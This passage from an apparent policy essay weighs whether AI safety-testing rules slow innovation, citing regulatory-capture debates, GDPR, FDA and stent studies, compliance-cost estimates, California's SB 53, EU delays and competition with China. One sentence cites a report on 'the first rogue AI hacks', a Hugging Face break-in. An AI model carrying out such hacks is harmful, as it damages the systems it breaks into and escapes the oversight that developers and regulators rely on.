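The two-firm example explains why AI companies often ask for regulation even if they want to release models quickly. Each firm would rather have both test (5) than both cut (3), so each gains from a rule that binds them both. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position. It has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

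Anthropic's policy says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. That would take the final judgement away from the companies, including Anthropic.

AI companies that support regulation may be seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. In 2023 Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of AI to avoid competing with free, open models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. Anthropic rejected the accusation.

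AI companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they want from regulation than their speeches are. While Altman was calling for a licensing agency in 2023, OpenAI was urging EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act that would have applied to its own models, according to documents obtained by *TIME*. Safety advocates had a similar complaint about Anthropic's private draft bill. OpenAI's Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. If both companies only wanted protection from smaller rivals, they would probably be on the same side.

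A rule can help large companies even if nobody designed it to. OpenAI could easily meet a duty to monitor a model after release, because it runs its models on its own servers, but a developer that publishes its weights would find this nearly impossible. Such a duty might still be sensible, because nobody can recall published weights. Legislators can therefore judge a proposal by who must comply and who would pay, without determining its supporters' motives. Under the state frontier laws, most of the cost falls on the large companies that have been asking for rules.

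## Whether testing rules slow innovation

Opponents of compulsory testing often say that it slows innovation. They may mean that it costs money, delays releases, favours large firms or pushes development abroad. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Rules cost money | Spending on compliance, compared with sales and with the cost of building a model |
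| Rules delay releases | Launch dates before and after a rule took effect, or in places with and without it |
| Rules favour large firms | The number of new competitors, and whether small firms stop growing just below a legal threshold |
| Rules move development abroad | Where companies train models and employ researchers, whatever the country they sell in |

Economists have measured effects like these in other industries. None of those industries closely resembles frontier AI, which has a few very large developers, so the results need some adjustment to apply to it.

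### Small firms and fixed costs

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used tax and patent records for 182,347 firms to study patenting near that threshold. Larger firms are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents drops just below 50 employees. To rule out other explanations, the paper looked at firms whose export markets grew for reasons outside their control. This growth normally led to more patents, but the effect was much smaller for firms with 45 to 49 employees, apparently because they did not want to reach 50.

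Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was only in incremental patents, but an earlier study comparing countries found instead that employment protection discouraged radical innovation.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had a larger effect on small software makers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect in May 2018, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Many of the missing apps would have been popular. The NBER research summary *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* puts the fall in successful new apps at more than 40%.

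In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Janßen and colleagues estimate that app users would lose 32% of their benefit in the long run, not counting the value of the extra privacy. The law covered any app with European users, so the researchers had few unaffected apps for comparison, and some of the decline may have had other causes.

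Compliance costs that make a hobbyist give up will not stop a frontier developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a current frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The GDPR also reduced advertising revenue, which testing rules do not affect. The app study is more relevant to start-ups that build products such as hiring software on other companies' models, because the EU's rules for high-risk systems will apply to them.

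Privacy law also seems to have helped at least one large company, Google. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR took effect, and that Google's share of the remaining business grew. The drop in suppliers was temporary.

### Testing a product and waiting for a decision

Testing takes time but produces information, whereas a finished application waiting in a regulator's queue only adds delay. Studies of American drug approval show how much of the delay a rule causes can come from the queue.

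In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for deadlines on its decisions, and the agency hired more reviewers. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) reports that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws. Companies still had to run their trials. Marginal Revolution (2006), an economics blog, says that before the fees, millions of dollars of investment were held up "for want of a much cheaper FDA reviewer".

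In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner, and could have lost at most about 56,000 years because of faster decisions. For the second figure, the researchers attributed to the fee laws all the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under them and later withdrew as unsafe, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

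Research on coronary stents, small tubes that hold open an artery of the heart, measures the value of testing itself. Until recently, a company selling a stent in Europe had to satisfy a private certifier that it was safe. The FDA also wanted proof that it worked, which usually took a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the two markets from 2004 to 2013:

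| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents a doctor could choose from, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both places | 10 months earlier | |
| Share of stents with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in Europe | 85% |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280 for those sold only in Europe | 1,313 |

European doctors had far more stents to choose from but knew much less about them. When a stent sold in Europe was also in an American trial, doctors' use of it became steadier and increased over time. Other stents showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town estimate that the combined benefit to patients and companies would have been greatest with trials at least 16 months longer than Europe required, which is close to American policy. Europe also benefited from American trials because its doctors could learn from the results.

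Both regions already required evidence of safety, so the study cannot measure the value of safety testing. In an article for the London School of Economics, Grennan and Town advise care in applying the results elsewhere. Nobody would test an AI model for 16 months when its successor may arrive in 11 weeks. But they also found that longer trials make more sense when existing products are good, because people lose less by waiting. That condition fits frontier AI well, since a programmer who had to wait three more weeks for GPT-6.2 would still have had Astra.

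The queue could be expensive for AI developers. The hypothetical company with sales of €20 billion would lose about €38 million in extra sales for each week of waiting, enough to pay about 75 government testers €500,000 each for a year. If the rule delayed competitors equally, the company would lose less, because its customers could not switch to a rival's newer model. Still, a regulator that saves money by employing too few testers may cost the industry far more than it saves. Developers could fund enough testers through fees, as drug companies do.

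Even some people who dislike regulation accept a short, fixed testing period. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new rules and thinks a catastrophe unlikely, but calls short delays to complete safety testing "a reasonable compromise". He is more doubtful about proposals to make developers wait three to nine months after a model's public release before using it in their own research. One reason is that public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's training systems.

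### What compliance costs AI developers

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated a developer's compliance costs under a draft of the AI Act that was stricter than the final law. It assumed that evaluating a small frontier model would take five extra staff three months, and that a larger model would take longer. It also included the cost of an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system.

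| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These percentages are low estimates. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and it counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of California's law, gives expert estimates that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs only "high tens of millions" of dollars. For an $80 million run, the same compliance work would add about 2% to the cost.

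The cost is small compared with sales on either calculation. A company with sales of €20 billion a year that released such a model every four weeks would spend about €18 million a year on compliance, or 0.09% of its sales. Long tests of agents have made evaluation more expensive since 2023, but the share would be below 1% even if the estimate were ten times too low.

Official estimates of compliance costs could plausibly be off by a factor of several. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". It asked chatbots to play compliance officers at companies covered by a Californian privacy rule that requires risk assessments. Two of them gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours for the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence too, but governments have a reason to understate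 the costs of rules they propose.

Some much higher figures are for high-risk AI products, not frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 per system and add up to 17% to its development cost. The Brussels think tank that produced the 17% figure has explained that it applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office expected compliance for a high-risk system to cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards, which would be a heavy expense for a start-up with ten employees.

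California's SB 53 probably costs developers less than the EU's rules, because it requires them to publish their frameworks and results but not to run any particular test. If a large developer with $20 billion in annual sales hired ten people to comply, at $500,000 each, the $5 million cost would be 0.025% of its sales.

The team would cost 1% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. If that company made a 10% profit, the team would use up a tenth of it, about four times the implicit tax that Aghion and colleagues found in France. AI developers are less likely than small French manufacturers to limit their growth to stay under a threshold, because a successful developer's revenue can double within a year and pass it quickly. California can also change the threshold. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic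 Risk* (2025), a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions.

The EU's threshold depends on computing power and has no exemption for low revenue, so a young European company that trains a very large model has the same main duties as Google. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the heaviest requirements in a draft of the EU's code "(mostly) feasible for big companies". A company that can invest €234 million in one model is not small, but it may have far fewer lawyers than Google.

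### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a month after SB 53 took effect, judged it too early to assess how such laws affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves. Their effect on innovation is also hard to measure, because SB 53 applied to all the leading American developers at once and nobody can observe how fast they would have innovated without it.

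A large slowdown would be difficult to miss, though. Developers released models faster in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast mostly covers the months since January. SB 53 might have delayed some releases by a few days, but it has not visibly slowed the companies.

The law's opponents had expected more harm from its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before and after launch, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). In August 2024 OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month. Two years later, Constantin reported that OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, which suggests that the law was not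 driving the company's engineers away.

SB 53 leaves out the testing that people were worried about, so its mild effects do not show that SB 1047 would have been harmless. SB 53 also gave less protection. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

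### Products that reached Europe late

Europe offers better evidence of delay, because companies have launched the same product on different dates in different places.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Nearly four months in 2023 | Questions from privacy regulators |
| Meta's AI assistant | About 18 months, until a limited version arrived in March 2025 | A privacy regulator's objection to training on users' posts |
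| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About five months, until spring 2025 | Competition rules that make Apple open its systems to rivals |
| Meta's Llama models that can read images | Withheld in 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, mostly concerning personal data |

These cases support the claim that European regulation delays AI products. They provide little evidence about safety testing, because the companies blamed privacy and competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all four decisions. Apple and Meta were also fighting the EU over the laws they blamed, so they had some reason to let European customers notice the delays.

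In each case the company held back a product, which is different from moving its research abroad. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU regardless of where they are trained, so a developer could not avoid it by moving a laboratory from Paris to California. To escape the Act, a company has to stay out of the European market, which would cost most large developers far more than the testing.

### The EU's postponed rules

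The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They did not delay the duties of frontier developers.

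Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not sensibly prepare. Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply, and most member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that built its own system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standards were published. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

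Opponents pointed out that people turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system would wait at least 16 months longer for protection. More than 120 campaign groups called the wider package, which also proposed to loosen privacy rules, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The delay was also unfair to companies that had prepared on time, since they paid for work that their slower competitors could put off.

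The EU had good reason to delay the duties while the standards were missing, because a duty that nobody can yet define costs money without making anyone safer. But it created part of the problem by setting a deadline before the standards were ready, and it confirmed the delay less than a week before that deadline. Companies may now spend less on preparing for 2027 in the hope of another postponement. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once the standards were complete. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they could arrive before the standards are finished.

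### Competition with China

Many American opponents of testing rules argue that any delay would help China. The strength of that argument depends greatly on whether a rule delays the release of finished models or slows the development of new ones.

If American developers were six months ahead of Chinese ones and a law made them hold each finished model for three weeks, the public would get American models a little over five months before comparable Chinese ones. The lead would not keep shrinking, because the developers could train the next model during the wait. A rule that slowed development itself by 5% would set them back about five weeks after two years and ten weeks after four. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause in training than against a short test before release. A government worried about military rivalry could also use a model itself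 while the public waited.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they launch a public chatbot and, since September 2025, to label AI-generated content. Meeting these requirements can take months, yet Chinese developers have kept producing strong models. That is evidence against the claim that any testing requirement would make a country lose the AI race. However, the Chinese tests mainly cover what a chatbot says and do not cover research, so they would slow a laboratory less than weeks of tests for hacking or biological weapons would.

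Chips have probably mattered more to the AI race than compliance has. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, hardware makes up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, while the compliance estimates come to at most about 2%.

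Testing rules might even protect an American lead if they also require good security. A foreign government that stole a model's weights would catch up quickly without paying for the training. Preventing one such theft would justify delaying a release by three weeks, provided that the testing agency secured any copies it kept.

The AI Act gives Chinese developers no formal advantage in the EU, because those that sell their models there have to meet the same duties as American developers. Enforcement may be harder against a company that has no European office and publishes its model weights for anyone to download. In countries with no AI law, an untested Chinese model could reach customers first.

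### Whether checks and clear rules can help

The opposite claim is that testing makes people more willing to use a new technology. Some of the best evidence comes from the stent study. Doctors used stents more as trial results came in, and Grennan and Town estimate that the European market would have been much smaller without any required testing.

Many consumers use AI without waiting for its safety to be verified. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Better testing might persuade more people to use AI, though survey answers are a poor guide to what people will do.

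Hospitals and banks are more likely to hold back from using AI models, because a bad model could cost them a great deal. Each now has to test a model itself or take the developer's word. If 100 banks each spent $200,000 testing the same model, they would spend $20 million and repeat much of each other's work. One thorough public test costing $2 million could replace much of that testing. Lorica also expects credible independent assessments to help companies compare models and insurers judge their risks. The saving depends on the tester publishing useful results, which CAISSI had stopped doing by August.

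Rules can also reduce costs by replacing worse ones. The frontier laws of California and New York are similar, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists differences, including New York's registration scheme and its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A developer can handle two such laws by following the stricter one everywhere. Compliance is harder when states disagree about which companies to regulate. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives the example of a Michigan bill that, regardless of computing power, covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation, which favours free markets, fears a confusing patchwork if five or ten more states write their own definitions, and suggests that they all follow the same national and international standards.

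According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of compliance with SB 53, if the federal standard is at least as strict. Developers would then have to meet only one standard, and Congress would not have to override the state's law.

Sudden orders are probably the most disruptive kind of regulation. The order that took Anthropic's frontier models offline in June came without warning and lasted 19 days. The 21-day wait in Warner's bill would be slightly longer, but developers could plan for it and customers would keep the models they already had. A testing law would not remove the government's power to issue such orders, but the required testing might find more problems before customers depended on the model.
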